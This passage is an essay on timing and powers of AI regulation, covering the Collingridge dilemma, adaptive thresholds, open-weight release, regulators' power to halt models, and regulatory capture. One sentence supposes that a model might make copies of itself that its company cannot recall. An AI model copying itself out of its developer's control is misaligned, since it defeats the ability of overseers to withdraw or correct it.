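In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

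AI shows how hard it is to time regulation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal included rules for particular uses such as hiring, but almost nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators had to add rules for those models later, and the Act came into force only in August 2024. Regulators now know much more about how AI agents misbehave, but they would have to restrain some of the most valuable companies in the world.

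Adaptive rules try to avoid the dilemma by giving an agency power early and letting it decide the details as evidence arrives. For example, the European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving cap uses the same idea. Such rules deal with the lack of knowledge fairly well, but they work only if the agency has its powers before the danger is obvious, learns faster than the technology changes, and can still reverse a mistake. An agency that takes a year to revise a standard will always be behind companies that release new models every few months.

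Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct quickly and cheaply. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, though it can't recall copies that thieves or the model itself have made. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw it. On this reasoning, governments should be more cautious about releasing the most capable models openly than about selling access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions on open models would soon lead to control over what people may research and publish, and that open models only months behind the frontier would make the restrictions futile. The second objection is strong while foreign developers keep releasing such models, but it doesn't show that publishing a more dangerous model would be wise.

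### The power to halt

Critics say that regulators who lack the power to stop a company can only record its mistakes. The Indian Express' *iMessage from Claude Mythos* argues that regulation is of little use if it always lags behind the companies, and that AI needs to be slowed down. Tests and audits do lose much of their value if a company can carry on despite an alarming report.

Aviation shows how a regulator's power to halt a technology can prevent harm and how it can fail. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, which prevented further crashes. The American regulator was among the last to act. It had left much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing, and this closeness to the company had helped a dangerous aircraft enter service.

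The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects similarly to Amodei's proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, he fears that the leading companies would write rules to exclude their rivals, and he says Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, though he has one for aligning AI. Officials might also abuse the power for political reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of state control over AI, and they want anyone who proposes strong powers to specify their limits.

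Lawmakers could reduce these dangers by letting an agency stop only a named model or training run, and only for a limited time. The agency would have to publish its evidence, and the company could appeal quickly to a court. These limits would not eliminate regulatory capture. A captured agency might spare the leading companies, which would leave the public no safer than if the agency had no power to stop them, or it might use that power against their smaller rivals, which would be worse.

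The government could halt AI development even without such a power. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a president could act alone by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry. A president probably would do so after a frightening accident. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, an emergency order that bypasses the normal process of government needs a stronger justification than a narrow power that Congress has debated and limited in advance.
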